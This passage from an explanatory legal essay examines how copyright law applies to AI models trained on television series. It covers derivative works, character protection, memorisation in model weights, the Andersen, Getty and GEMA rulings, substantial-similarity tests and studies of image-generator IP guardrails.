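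Her fair use defence failed partly because the book's aim was to entertain *Seinfeld* fans between episodes, much as the show did. The judges explained that, under the statute, a derivative work may be one in which someone has "transformed" the original, for example by turning a novel into a film. Such a work is "transformative" in the fair use sense only if it has a further purpose, such as criticism. A developer whose model turns old episodes into new ones can truthfully say that it transforms them, but on this reasoning saying so would help to prove the owner's case.

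There was no evidence that the quiz had harmed the show, and *Seinfeld*'s audience grew after it came out. The court still counted the effect on the market against Golub, because her book filled a niche that belonged to the owner, who was entitled to leave it empty. The same reasoning would protect a creator who deliberately ended a series and wants no more episodes.

### When early episodes fall out of copyright

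Copyright expires one work at a time, so the early episodes of a long series will enter the public domain before the later ones. The Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court in Chicago, dealt with such a series in *Leslie Klinger v. Conan Doyle* (2014). Arthur Conan Doyle had published 56 stories and four novels about Sherlock Holmes between 1887 and 1927, and by the time of the ruling the American copyrights had expired on all but the last ten stories. Leslie Klinger, who had co-edited a collection of new Holmes stories by modern writers, wanted to publish another without paying Conan Doyle's estate for a licence.

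The estate argued that Holmes and Watson were "round" characters, whom their author kept developing until the end. According to the Berkeley Technology Law Journal's *Klinger v. Conan Doyle Estate, Ltd* (2014), the estate's view was that a "flat" character would be complete in the first story and could lose protection with it, but a round one would stay protected until the last story's copyright expired. The judges replied that this distinction had nothing to do with copyright. The estate also said that longer protection would encourage authors to write more, but the court thought it might instead encourage them to keep reusing old characters, while leaving less material for everyone else. The Stanford Copyright and Fair Use Center's *Klinger v. Conan Doyle Estate, Ltd* notes that the estate's theory would have protected Holmes for 135 years, which the court regarded as close to perpetual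 copyright. Once a story's copyright expires, its characters become "fair game", a phrase Liebler quotes from the opinion.

The estate kept its rights in whatever the last ten stories added to the characters, if the additions were original enough. Its lawyer told the ABA Journal that the court had not ruled on whether Klinger's new book infringed, and that it remained to be seen whether writers could use Holmes without drawing on his later development. Those ten copyrights have since expired.

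For most television, the question is decades away. The same 95-year term would protect the 1940 *Tom and Jerry* cartoons until the end of 2035, assuming that the studio renewed the copyrights as the old law required. The lawyer's doubt will then apply strongly to neural networks. A writer can reread the public-domain stories and stick to them, but a model trained on the entire run will also have learned the character's later redesign and catchphrases, and may put them into a scene unprompted. Training only on the public-domain episodes would reduce the risk, though a model built on a general-purpose one may already have learned the later version.

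### A new story with an old cast

The old studio's writers did not write the plot of the generated *Tom and Jerry* cartoon about the computer cable, and a claim that it copied an earlier plot would probably fail. But the cartoon contains Tom and Jerry, who easily satisfy the Ninth Circuit's three-part test. Artists have drawn them consistently for decades, and they are clearly distinct from an ordinary cat and mouse. Under the reasoning in the *Rocky* case, the cartoon is a derivative work, and without a licence it infringes unless a defence such as fair use applies.

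Adding more original material would not change this. The Ninth Circuit agreed in the *Top Gun* case that a copier cannot escape liability by pointing to the parts he did not copy. It also said that two plots become less similar as a writer adds and removes events, so a new plot helps against a claim over the plot, but not against one over the characters. Fan films are not exempt from this test, as Paramount's lawsuit against the makers of the *Star Trek* film *Axanar* showed, though they may have other defences.

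Changing how the characters behave is unlikely to be enough either. The shy, naive Cartman that Fable's researchers imagined would still look and sound like Cartman. The makers of the underground comics also drew Disney's characters acting badly out of character, and they lost in court. A change of personality might matter more for a live-action character, whose protection depends largely on traits, especially if the new version had a different name and face.

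The same episode would be lawful if the owner of the series made or licensed it, because the owner already has the right to make derivative works. It would still be a derivative work, because that depends on what the episode takes from earlier ones.

An episode with new characters in an old setting is harder to judge. Anderson reused Rocky's apartment and gym, and the judge mentioned both but based his ruling on the characters. Someone who asks a model for a new family in Springfield, without the Simpsons, has avoided the clearest form of infringement. But if the model draws the Simpsons' street as the show's artists drew it, or gives the new father Homer's face with a moustache, the owner can claim that the street or the face infringes its copyright.

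## Does training on a series make the model, or everything it produces, a derivative work?

A model trained on *The Simpsons* can also draw a street that looks nothing like Springfield, and under the tests described so far, the show's owner would have no claim over that picture. Copyright owners have tried two broader arguments. One is that everything a model generates is a derivative work, because the model learned from their works. The other is that the model's weights are a copy of those works, or a derivative work based on them, so anyone who shares the model may infringe before it generates anything. American judges have rejected the argument about outputs. The argument about weights is unresolved, and the answer probably depends on the model.

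### The claim that every output is derivative

In 2023 the cartoonist Sarah Andersen and two other artists sued Stability AI, the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion, along with DeviantArt and Midjourney, whose image services they said relied on it. They argued that Stability had copied billions of images from the internet and that training stored compressed versions of them in the program. They said the program makes new pictures only by blending these compressed versions, so every new picture comes from copies of copyrighted images and must be a derivative work. *Judge Orrick rejects “21st century collage tool” theory of Sarah Anderson’s lawsuit* (2023), on the blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World, reproduces the passage in which the artists called the program "a 21st-century collage tool".

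The artists conceded that a generated picture was unlikely to closely match any particular training image, but argued that this did not matter. They relied on *Range Road*, a 2012 case in which the Ninth Circuit held that music companies did not have to prove substantial similarity when they had evidence that a bar had played their songs. The artists argued that they did not have to prove it either, because Stability had copied their pictures whole.

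Judge William Orrick, of the federal trial court in San Francisco, dismissed this claim in October 2023 but let the artists amend it. In *Andersen et al v. Stability AI Ltd. et al* (2023) he found it implausible that every training image was under copyright, or that every output drew on the copyrighted ones. He also doubted that the claim could survive without some allegation of similarity, even if the artists fixed those problems. In one case he cited, a company had cut up a photographer's pictures and fused them with other images in its advertisements. The resulting collages were derivative works partly because the photographs were still recognisable. By that reasoning, calling the program a collage tool would not have been enough even if the description had been accurate. The description was also technically doubtful, because a diffusion model generates images from noise without retrieving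 its training images.

Three weeks later another judge of the same court, Vince Chhabria, was blunter in *Kadrey et al v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2023). Richard Kadrey and other authors had sued over LLaMA, a language model trained on their books, and Chhabria explained why *Range Road* did not help them. In that case, someone sent by the music companies reported hearing their songs performed at the bar, and the owners offered no evidence to the contrary. The court did not need to compare the performances with the songs, because the bar had performed the songs themselves. An output of LLaMA is not the book that Meta copied during training, so the authors had to show that the output contained some of the book, but they had not described a single output. According to NYU's *Court Dismisses Most Claims in Authors’ Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, the Kadrey plaintiffs left the claim out of their amended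 complaint.

The writers Paul Tremblay and Sarah Silverman made the same claim against OpenAI. They submitted summaries of their books that ChatGPT had written, and said the summaries were accurate. But they based the claim on the theory that "every output" infringed, without alleging that any particular output was similar to one of their books. The judge dismissed the claim in *Tremblay et al v. OpenAI, Inc. et al* (2024), again with leave to amend.

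An October 2025 ruling in New York suggests what kind of claim would have worked. Judge Sidney Stein compared ChatGPT's summaries of books by George R.R. Martin, one of the claimants, with the originals. Martin's novels were the basis for *Game of Thrones*. Stein concluded that one summary conveyed the feel of the original by "parroting the plot, characters, and themes", as IPWatchdog's *OpenAI Loses Bid to Dismiss Multi-District Class Action Over ChatGPT Outputs* (2025) reports. He let the claim go ahead because a reasonable jury could find the summaries substantially similar to the books. Earlier that year, he had held that summaries of news articles were not substantially similar to the articles. OpenAI's models had produced both sets of summaries, and the rulings differed because of the summaries' content.

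### What "based upon" requires

The claim that all of a neural network's outputs are derivative works has a plausible basis in the statute's phrase "based upon." In everyday English, the phrase describes those outputs fairly well, because every training example changed the network's weights a little, and without the examples the network would produce only noise.

That reading is far too broad. It would give each owner of the five billion images used to train Stable Diffusion a veto over every picture it produced, including pictures that resembled none of theirs. In the *E.T.* case, the Ninth Circuit had already refused to read the words so loosely, and Chhabria relied on that decision. The statute's examples also weigh against the broad reading. A translation or a film version presents the earlier work in a new form, and someone who knows the original would recognize it.

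The artists' best reply is that a developer makes billions of copies to train a model, which a person who learns to draw by looking at cartoons does not do. This is true, and it is why the claim over the training copies survived in *Andersen* when nearly everything else in the first complaint failed. But it is an objection to what the developer did before training, so it doesn't give the artists any rights in a later picture that contains nothing of theirs.

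Some of Orrick's objections disappear for a single-series model. If a developer fine-tuned a video model only on clips from *Tom and Jerry*, every output would depend on weights adjusted to those clips. The owner of the cartoons would still have to show similarity. If a user asked the model for an empty beach at dusk, the sand and water would probably come from the base model's earlier training, and the owner would have to find something in the beach that belonged to it. Most people would use the model to make cartoons with Tom and Jerry in them, and the owner could sue over the characters in those without arguing that training makes every output a derivative work. That argument would only extend the owner's claim to outputs that contain nothing recognisable, which the owner has the least reason to care about.

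### The claim that the weights are a copy

Whether the weights contain a copy matters most to people who had no part in the training. DeviantArt, for instance, did not train Stable Diffusion but built it into its own product. If the model contains copies of Andersen's cartoons, DeviantArt may have copied them just by installing it. A fan who uploads a LoRA file for a television series would face the same risk.

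American law leaves room for the idea that a model could be a copy of the series it was trained on. The U.S. Code defines a copy as a material object from which a work can be perceived "either directly or with the aid of a machine or device". A hard disk with an episode on it is therefore a copy, even though nobody can watch the episode without a machine. The question is whether the series can be perceived from a model in the same way.

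The writers suing Meta made a weaker claim, that LLaMA was a derivative work because it could not function without the "expressive information" taken from their books. Chhabria called this "nonsensical", since nobody could understand the model as a recasting or adaptation of any of the books. He was ruling on a claim that the model had benefited from the books, whereas Andersen had argued that the works were still inside the model.

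Andersen and the other artists had compared the model to a folder of billions of JPEG files. The defendants replied that five billion images could not fit into the program. In 2023 Orrick found the artists' account unclear and told them to explain what they meant by "compressed copies". Their amended complaint added more artists and quoted Stability's chief executive, who had said that the company compressed 100,000 gigabytes of images into a two-gigabyte file that could "recreate" any of them. It also cited academic papers in which Stable Diffusion had produced pictures very similar to some of its training images.

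The chief executive's boast can't be literally true. If a two-gigabyte file were divided equally among five billion images, each would get about three bits, which is less than a computer normally uses to store one letter. The defendants were right that the model could not hold all of its training images, but it could still store a few in detail by keeping almost nothing of the rest.

In August 2024, in *Andersen et al v. Stability AI Ltd. et al*, Orrick allowed the claims over the model itself to proceed. One was that the trained model is an infringing copy or derivative work, and another was that distributing it amounts to distributing the artists' pictures. He wrote that both depended on whether the model contains protected works "in some manner". At that stage, the claims could proceed even if the model contained the works only as "algorithmic or mathematical representations", because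 a film is still a film when stored on videotape or a disc.

Judges assume that the facts in a complaint are true when they decide a motion to dismiss, so Judge Orrick's ruling does not establish that Stable Diffusion contains Andersen's cartoons. Stability says that any reproduction of training images is a glitch, while the artists say that the program works this way by design. Orrick left that dispute for a later stage of the case, when the court could consider evidence.

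The U.S. Copyright Office's position on memorised material is compatible with both judges' rulings. The Office applies it to the right to prepare derivative works as well as to the right of reproduction. Under this position, the legal question depends on a measurement of what the model has memorised. Even if the model has memorised a lot, the developer may still argue fair use.

### Measuring memorisation

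Most of the careful measurements of memorization so far concern text, where it is easy to tell whether two passages are the same. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word, or part of a word, so researchers can calculate how likely it is to produce an exact passage from a book. For a 50-word passage, the chance is about one in a quadrillion if the model gives each correct word a probability of 50%, and about 60% if it gives each correct word 99%. A model is very unlikely to give a long, unusual passage a probability that high unless it has stored the passage.

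In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) ran more than 3,000 experiments, using their own technique to measure how much of 200 books had been memorised by 14 models whose developers had published the weights. Most of the models had not memorised most of the books, either whole or in part. But Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised some books entirely, including *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, and could produce nearly all of that novel word for word.

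These results are awkward for both sides in the lawsuits. Developers who say that models learn only patterns have to explain why Cooper and colleagues could extract the *Harry Potter* novel, and authors who say that a model contains every book in its training data have to explain why the same researchers could not extract other books. *Harry Potter* was probably easier to extract because people have posted and quoted it all over the internet, so its text would have appeared many times in the training data. If so, a general-purpose video model is more likely to have memorised a famous shot from a hit series, which may appear in thousands of trailers and fan edits, than a whole episode of an obscure one.

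Exact matching works less well for pictures. Two frames can look identical to a viewer and differ in nearly every pixel, so researchers have to decide how close is close enough. Copyright infringement also doesn't require an exact match. A network may be able to draw Homer Simpson from any angle without reproducing any one frame of the show. A test that looks only for matching frames would detect no memorisation, even though copyright protects the character himself. Orrick's second ruling left open the possibility that a model contains a protected character, because he wrote that the models might contain the artists' works "or their protected elements". How much of a character a model must retain before its weights count as a copy is still an open question.

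### Two rulings in one week: London and Munich

In November 2025, British and German courts ruled a week apart on whether a model can be a copy, and reached opposite results. Neither decision binds an American judge, but both courts had gone further into the question than American courts, which were still deciding whether the claims could go ahead.

The London case was also about Stable Diffusion. Getty Images, which licenses stock photographs, accused Stability of using 12 million of its pictures for training. During the case it withdrew its main copyright claim because, according to the news site BusinessCloud, it could not prove that the training happened in the United Kingdom. It kept a narrower claim under a rule against importing infringing copies. An imported article can count as an infringing copy if making it in the UK would have been an infringement, and Getty argued that the model's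 weights met this test.

Getty argued that making the model's weights would have infringed copyright, not that the weights stored its photographs, according to *Getty Images v Stability AI*, an analysis by the Irish law firm William Fry. In *Getty Images v Stability AI* (2025), the High Court judge, Joanna Smith, accepted part of the argument, agreeing that an "article" can be intangible, such as a model. She also found that exposure to infringing copies had changed the weights, as Simkins' *Secondary ruling in Getty’s UK showdown with Stability AI* (2025) describes. But this did not make the model an infringing copy, because the weights had learned patterns and features and had never stored the pictures.

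In November 2024 the German society GEMA, which collects royalties for more than 100,000 composers, songwriters and publishers, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine German songs. GEMA said that ChatGPT reproduced large parts of them nearly word for word in answer to simple questions. On 11 November 2025 a regional court in Munich found that the lyrics were "reproducibly contained" in the models GPT-4 and GPT-4o, in the words of the case summary *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)*. The judges held that OpenAI had infringed copyright both by memorising the lyrics in the models and by reproducing them in ChatGPT's answers.

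OpenAI relied on an exception in German law for text and data mining, which lets people copy works in order to analyse them automatically. *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA’s claim against OpenAI for unauthorised reproduction* (Meese, 2025) reports that the court accepted that this covered copying to prepare the training data, but not the training itself. According to a summary by the law firm CMS, this was because the training had taken in the lyrics themselves and not merely abstract information about them. The judges also rejected OpenAI's argument that users alone were responsible for ChatGPT's output.

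The Regional Court of Munich I ordered OpenAI to stop reproducing the lyrics and storing them on any infrastructure in Germany, and upheld GEMA's claims for information and damages. GEMA lost only on a side issue, its claim that ChatGPT had violated personality rights by attributing altered lyrics to the songwriters (Taylor Wessing, *Regional Court of Munich I*, 2025).

The two decisions conflict less than their results suggest. The Munich judges had evidence that the model reproduced the songs, while Getty did not argue in London that the model contained its photographs. Neither court held that training on a work is enough to make the weights a copy of it. It is harder to tell where the courts do disagree, because Smith did not have to decide whether a model that could reproduce Getty's photographs on request would be a copy of them. Her conclusion that the weights hold only learned patterns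 might be difficult to apply to such a model, since a pattern detailed enough to reproduce a photograph is hard to distinguish from a stored photograph.

Both cases went to appeal. The case summary lists *GEMA* as pending at Munich's higher regional court. Getty received permission to appeal on 16 December 2025, according to Shepherd and Wedderburn's *Getty Images v Stability AI*. A 2026 article by the law firm Pinsent Masons, *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*, said the Court of Appeal would hear the case that week.

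### Why a single-series model is likelier to memorise

A model fine-tuned on one show has far more room for each hour of footage than a general-purpose model has. The *Tom and Jerry* researchers trained a model with five billion weights on just under seven hours of cartoons. At two bytes per weight, a common format, the model takes up about ten gigabytes. The cartoons would take up about three gigabytes as standard-definition video compressed for modest streaming quality. So the model was larger than a watchable copy of the cartoons, whereas Stable Diffusion had a few bits for each training image.

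A model with enough capacity to store the series has not necessarily stored it. Most of its weights were already in use for what it had learned before it was trained on the series, and neural networks store video inefficiently. A LoRA file is much smaller, often a few hundred megabytes or less. It could not hold seven hours of animation at watchable quality, but it could easily hold the details of a dozen faces and some memorable shots. The file needs the base model to work, but that is probably no defence, because the statute covers copies that can be perceived with the aid of a machine or device, such as a disc that needs a player.

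Repetition also matters. The developer of a general-purpose model may train it on a typical clip only a few times. Someone who fine-tunes on one show has little material and usually trains on it many times, and the same few characters appear in nearly every clip. Training the *Tom and Jerry* model took about 1,900 chip-hours for each hour of cartoon. A developer who wants Tom to look right will also keep training until he does.

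The higher risk of copying in single-series models is an inference from how training works, and someone would have to measure it for each model. The *Tom and Jerry* model offers some evidence against it, because it could follow a hundred plots that no cartoon had used and so was not simply replaying old episodes. But a model can make up a new story and still draw a shot almost exactly as an animator drew it in 1945, and the paper reports no test for that.

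The simplest check is to search for the training frames closest to the generated cartoons, as Hassan and Crandall did. A developer could run a better test by leaving some episodes out of training as a control, then checking whether the generated scenes are closer to the training episodes than to the omitted ones. Running the same test on the base model would show what it had already learned about the series. For *Tom and Jerry*, cartoons from after 1948 could serve as the control.

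These tests would be much cheaper in a lawsuit over one series than in a case like *Andersen*. An expert could compare every generated shot with seven hours of film, and the developer would have a short list of the clips used in training. If the model reproduced whole shots, the model file would be a copy of parts of the episodes under the Copyright Office's view. A fan who put the file online would be distributing those parts, even if nobody used it to make a scene.

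## Where does the line fall between inspired and infringing episodes?

A copyright owner who objects to a new episode usually has to show that the episode itself, whatever the model has stored in its weights, is substantially similar to the series. American courts have no formula for this. Judge Learned Hand, whose account of the problem lawyers still quote most often, wrote in 1960 that decisions must "inevitably be ad hoc". Lawsuits between television companies still give some idea of where the line falls.

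### Levels of abstraction

Judge Learned Hand addressed where copyright protection stops in *Nichols v. Universal Pictures*, a 1930 Second Circuit case. Anne Nichols had written *Abie's Irish Rose*, a play in which a Jewish man marries an Irish Catholic woman and their fathers quarrel about it. Universal's film *The Cohens and the Kellys* also had quarrelling Jewish and Irish families whose children married. Hand pointed out that a play can be described in increasingly general terms by leaving out more of its incidents. The most general description might be one sentence on what the play is about, or just its title. At some level of generality copyright protection stops, because otherwise playwrights could prevent other people from using their ideas. The quarrelling families were too general to protect, so Nichols lost.

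Hand did not say how to find the point. Zechariah Chafee, a law professor, later proposed that copyright covers the "pattern" of a work, meaning the sequence of events and the way the characters interact. Hand also thought that a character might be protected on its own if the author had developed it enough. Thomas and Weiss, two Los Angeles lawyers, trace the Second Circuit's law on fictional characters to this case.

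A dispute over *Star Wars* shows how the levels work on screen. Twentieth Century-Fox released the film in 1977, and a year later Universal brought out *Battlestar Galactica* as both a film and a series on ABC. Fox sued, listing at least 34 similarities, and Judge Thomas Tang repeated 13 of them in *Twentieth Century-Fox Film Corporation v. MCA, Inc.* (1983). Some are very general, such as a war between a galaxy's democratic and totalitarian forces, or a heroine imprisoned by the enemy. Others are more specific, such as a leading character returning home to find the house destroyed, non-human musicians playing in a cantina or casino, spaceships that look old and used, and an awards ceremony at the end.

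The trial judge ruled for Universal before trial, but the Ninth Circuit reversed in 1983 because reasonable people could disagree about whether Universal had taken only the idea of *Star Wars* or also its expression. The court did not decide which, so the case is not an example of infringement. It does suggest that enough moderate similarities can get a copyright owner to a jury. An owner can't count on that now, since most lawsuits over film and television scripts end before trial with a ruling for the defendant.

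### The Ninth Circuit's two-part test

The *Battlestar* judges relied on a test their court had devised a few years earlier, in a case about McDonald's commercials and the children's show *H.R. Pufnstuf*. The show, launched on NBC in 1969, was about a boy who lives on an island of costumed creatures, moving trees and talking books. In 1970 an advertising agency approached its creators, Sid and Marty Krofft, about using the characters in a McDonald's campaign. The agency wrote that it was going ahead and would need to pay them, then told Marty Krofft by telephone that the campaign was off, although it had already won the account. It hired former Krofft employees to design the costumes and sets, and the performer who did all the show's voices to do some of the voices in the commercials.

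After the McDonaldland commercials began in January 1971, the Kroffts could not get new licensing deals, and a touring ice show replaced its Pufnstuf characters with McDonaldland ones.

In *Sid & Marty Krofft Television Productions, Inc. v. McDonald's Corporation* (1977), Judge James Carter worried that infringement would be too easy to prove if it required only ownership, access and similarity. Someone with the copyright in a cheap plaster nude could then threaten almost anyone else who made one. He therefore divided similarity into two tests. The extrinsic test compared the works' ideas, using criteria that people can list, such as subject matter and setting, and allowed expert testimony. The intrinsic test compared their expression, based on how an ordinary reasonable person would respond, without experts or point-by-point analysis.

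McDonald's admitted taking the idea of a fantasy land full of odd characters, but argued that the details differed. Pufnstuf wore a yellow and green dragon suit with a cummerbund, while Mayor McCheese wore pink tails and a diplomat's sash. Carter doubted that an ordinary viewer would notice such differences, "let alone a child". He thought the commercials had captured the "total concept and feel" of the show. The court upheld the jury's finding of infringement but sent its $50,000 award back for recalculation. McDonald's eventually paid more than $1 million to settle, according to Santos (2011) in *Hindsight*.

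The extrinsic test has since become stricter. As the Ninth Circuit's *Skidmore v. Led Zeppelin* sets it out, judges now separate protected from unprotected material and compare specific elements of expression. For a scripted show, these are mainly the plot, themes, dialogue, mood, setting, pace, characters and sequence of events. The intrinsic test still depends on the ordinary observer, and a claimant has to pass both tests. The jury in *Skidmore* found no extrinsic similarity between the two songs, so it never reached the intrinsic test.

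The costume comparison that Carter called improper would therefore be a normal part of the extrinsic stage today. A studio must identify the expression that a generated episode shares with its show before it can rely on a jury's impression that the two feel alike.

### Access no longer lowers the bar

*Krofft* also introduced to the Ninth Circuit the "inverse ratio rule", under which a claimant with strong evidence of access needed to show less similarity. The court conceded that nobody could quantify this trade-off. In *Skidmore* the Ninth Circuit abolished the rule, saying that it "defies logic, and creates uncertainty for the courts and the parties". Four other federal appeals courts, including the Second Circuit, had already rejected it.

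A developer who trains a model on every episode of a series has about as much access to it as anyone could have, so under the old rule the owner could have argued that even a loose resemblance was enough. Now training records help the owner prove only that copying took place. To prove copying, the owner may also point to similarities in unprotected material, such as a shared premise. But the new episode infringes only if it contains enough of the series' protected expression.

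### Reminding viewers of Superman

Judges in the Second Circuit consider whether an average lay observer would find the works substantially similar, rather than dividing the question into extrinsic and intrinsic tests. If the original mixes protected and unprotected material, they imagine a "more discerning observer" who disregards the unprotected part.

The court's best-known television case began when ABC asked for a licence to make a series about Superman's youth, and Superman's owners refused. ABC then commissioned *The Greatest American Hero*. Ralph Hinkley, a divorced schoolteacher with untidy blond hair, receives a caped red suit from a spaceship and loses the instructions. In the suit he can fly, run very fast and survive bullets, but he screams in the air, crashes into walls and cowers when anyone shoots at him. When he first holds the suit up to himself in a mirror, he recites Superman's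 line about a bird and a plane but ends it with his own name.

In *Warner Bros. Inc. v. American Broadcasting Co* (1983), Judge Jon Newman upheld a ruling that ABC had won without a trial. But he rejected ABC's argument that each trait its hero, Hinkley, shared with Superman was an idea anyone could use. Newman thought this would leave characters with almost no protection, because an author creates a character by combining traits. He compared the combinations and found Hinkley "profoundly different" from Superman. He also found that the show's jokes about Superman did not infringe, because they drew attention to the difference.

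Warner Bros. had commissioned a survey in which 33% of people who saw the first episode said that Hinkley reminded them of Superman. Newman held that this could not change the result, because a character can bring another to mind without being substantially similar to it, and the public is not familiar with substantial similarity as a legal concept. He would have sent a case to a jury if a character had Superman's appearance, manner and skills but worked for criminals. Jurors would then have to decide whether he was "Superman gone astray or a new addition to the superhero genre".

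Newman's opinion also explains why differences help some defendants and not others. A story unfolds in sequence, so someone who copies a long stretch and adds new incidents has still copied that stretch. People see a drawing all at once, so changes to it can make the whole less similar. Viewers learn about a character on screen gradually, as with a story, but also form an immediate impression of his looks, as with a drawing. Someone using a video model can easily change a character's looks, but has to change them enough to alter that impression.

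Both McDonald's agency and ABC had talked to the owners about using their characters and then gone ahead without a deal, so that doesn't explain why only ABC won. But the Kroffts made their show for children, and Newman said he would have been more concerned if ABC's had been a Saturday-morning children's series. ABC had also given its hero his own personality, whereas the agency had hired people who had worked on the Kroffts' show.

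### Two rulings on AI outputs

The October 2025 decision that let novelists sue over ChatGPT's summaries also covered something much closer to a new episode. The novelists had submitted ChatGPT's outline for an alternative sequel to one of George R.R. Martin's books. According to Loeb & Loeb's *In Re OpenAI Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation* (2025), Judge Sidney Stein held that a jury applying the more discerning observer test could find the outline substantially similar because it used protectable elements of Martin's setting, plot and characters. An outline has no pictures and hardly any of the author's wording, and this one described events Martin had not written. The ruling fits the decision about the unsolicited *Rocky IV* treatment, in which a new plot did not excuse borrowed characters.

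Judge Stein was only deciding whether to dismiss the claim, so Saul Ewing's *Class of Authors Can Pursue Copyright Infringement Claims Against OpenAI in SDNY* overstates his ruling when it describes him as finding that ChatGPT's outputs were substantially similar to the books. He relied on two outputs, both about Martin's work, as Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Can't Nix Claims ChatGPT Outputs Infringe Copyrights* (2025) reported, and he took no position on fair use.

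The other ruling concerns a single picture. In 2024 Alcon Entertainment, which owns the film *Blade Runner 2049*, refused to let Tesla use imagery from the film at a promotional event. Alcon says that Tesla and its chief executive, Elon Musk, then used an AI generator to make a substitute within a few hours, and Musk showed it to the audience. Loeb & Loeb's *Alcon Entertainment, LLC v. Tesla, Inc* reports that the judge saw "general similarities" between this picture and the film's best-known still, and refused to dismiss the case.

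Much of that decision concerned how the picture was made rather than how it looked. Alcon also claimed that someone had copied the still, or even the whole film, into the generator to make the picture. The judge found this plausible because Tesla already had a high-resolution copy of the still and Musk controls a company with an image generator. Tesla argued that intermediate copying does not count if the final picture is different, but the judge rejected this because Alcon was suing over the earlier copying as well as the picture.

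Alcon has not yet proved that anyone uploaded anything. If its theory succeeds, a person who gives a video generator a frame from a series could infringe even if the resulting scene is not substantially similar to the series. Fair use might still excuse that person, and the judge in Tesla's case also left that defence for later.

### Why a style is free

On 25 March 2025 OpenAI released a tool in ChatGPT that could redraw a photograph in any style the user named. Huge numbers of people chose the style of Studio Ghibli, the Japanese animation studio that made *My Neighbor Totoro*. *Ghibli, Ghiblification, Copyright and Style* (Authors Alliance, 2025) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, adopted a Ghibli-style portrait of himself and announced that ChatGPT had gained a million users in one hour. Some fans of the studio were upset. *Inside the history of ChatGPT's viral Studio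 Ghibli-style images* (O'Brien and Parvini, 2025) reports that the studio's co-founder Hayao Miyazaki said he was "utterly disgusted" by a demonstration of AI animation in 2016.

In Arnall Golden Gregory's *The Fine Line Between Inspiration and Infringement*, a lawyer who used AI to restyle a professional headshot says that the result clearly resembled Studio Ghibli's work, but that copyright does not protect general artistic styles. The lawyers in TechRadar's *Is ChatGPT's Studio Ghibli craze a copyright timebomb?* agree that the style is not protected, but think some uses of it might infringe.

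Copyright does not protect an animator's style, even though style is part of how an animator draws and the Ninth Circuit's jury instruction describes expression as the "how" of a work. Copyright protects the "how" of particular works. A style is what many drawings have in common apart from what each one shows, which puts it near the general end of Hand's series. It is also a way of making pictures, and the statute excludes methods and concepts from protection. If Ghibli owned soft painted backgrounds and round, simple faces, it could stop other animators from drawing scenes that its own artists had never imagined.

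Judges have not kept style and expression perfectly separate. The phrase "total concept and feel" comes close to describing a style. In 1987 a federal judge in New York counted style as one ingredient of expression when he ruled that a film poster infringed Saul Steinberg's *New Yorker* cover of Manhattan. But the poster had also copied details of individual buildings. In a lawsuit over an animated series, a shared style would probably strengthen a claim based on more specific similarities, but would be very unlikely to win the case by itself.

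The U.S. Copyright Office has suggested that imitating a style may harm its creator's market even when no output is substantially similar to any one work. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler expected this theory to attract criticism because it appears in neither the statute nor any controlling decision. The Office was discussing whether training is fair use, and its argument would not make a Ghibli-style portrait an infringing copy.

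### Characters that the user did not name

Someone who asks only for a style or a type of character may still get a protected character. *Fantastic Copyrighted Beasts and How (Not) to Generate Them* (He, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested 50 well-known characters on five image generators and one video generator. Given the prompt "videogame, plumber", models consistently drew Nintendo's Mario. On the image model studied most closely, prompts with the characters' names produced about 60% of the characters, and 60-word descriptions without the names produced about 48%. Five keywords did almost as well as a description if they were words that often appeared beside the character's name in a large collection of image captions. The models tested are now old, but the pattern has persisted.

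*Evaluating Intellectual Property Guardrails of Generative Image Models* (Hoag, Modas and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger test that Sony researchers ran in March 2026, with 14 image generators and 201 subjects, including cartoon and video game characters, celebrities and company logos. Prompts that described a subject without naming it produced recognisable characters, people or logos in 27–28% of attempts on average, and the services refused only 7–8% of these prompts. Overall refusal rates ranged from zero for the three models that the researchers ran on their own machines to about half for one of Amazon's models. Famous subjects appeared 1.7 times as often as obscure ones, so a generator is probably more likely to reproduce the star of a hit series than a minor character.

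Sony has an interest in the subject because it owns a lot of entertainment, and there are two other reasons to treat the figures as rough. First, the researchers had a language model write the descriptions with a particular character in mind, and very few people would write a 60-word description of Wonder Woman unintentionally. Second, the model they used to judge the pictures was right only 67.7% of the time on a test set that people had labelled. Its published scores imply that it wrongly flagged nearly half of the pictures in that set that didn't show the intended subject. Many of those pictures were probably near misses, which are harder to judge, so the error rate in the main experiment may have been lower.

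These results matter in court because a person can infringe copyright in the United States without meaning to. A copyright owner can also use them to explain how a user who never mentioned a show could have made something so similar to it. This issue is likely to come up in cases such as Disney's lawsuit against the video service MiniMax.

### Why a similarity score cannot decide

Researchers have tried to build software that detects infringement. *CopyJudge* (2025) describes a system that breaks a picture into elements, removes the common ones, scores the similarity of the rest and reports infringement if the score passes a threshold. Its designers modelled it on a Second Circuit procedure for software cases, which *Beyond Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) summarises as filtering out unprotected elements before comparing what remains. But no court has set a threshold, and a programmer's choice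 would not bind a jury.

Automated scores can be consistent without being legally correct. *Probing Stylistic Appropriation using Large Language Models* (2026), a study of EU law, presents ten automated evaluators, and nearly all of their average scores came within 0.1 of the expected values. Because the researchers had written the test cases themselves, they treated this as evidence of stable measurement, not of legal validity. They note that even human experts disagree about when a character is distinctive enough to protect. *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (2025), a mathematical treatment of copyright and generative models, takes substantial similarity as given and suggests that a precise definition may be impossible.

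Many systems measure whether a picture is recognisable, which is roughly what Warner Bros. measured in its survey about Hinkley. Hoag and colleagues say explicitly that the legal test is different from theirs. A filter's rules may also be stricter or looser than the law. In *InGuard* (2026), a test for image filters, the filter should block five characters, including SpongeBob SquarePants and the robot cat Doraemon, and let everything else through. It therefore scores well if it allows SpongeBob's friend Patrick Star, whom copyright very probably protects, or a Doraemon lookalike, even one that a jury might find very similar to the original.

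### Five videos from one model

Suppose a studio makes *Low Tide Ferry*, an animated comedy about a boat that takes the newly dead across a river. Captain Brack is a one-eyed heron in a yellow oilskin who carries a brass ear trumpet and counts everything in sevens. Pim, the ship's cook, is a mole who wears a saucepan as a hat and is terrified of water. The artists use thick brown outlines and only two colours, teal and orange. Someone without a licence fine-tunes a video model on all thirty episodes, generates five videos and posts them online. Fair use and the lawfulness of the training are separate questions.

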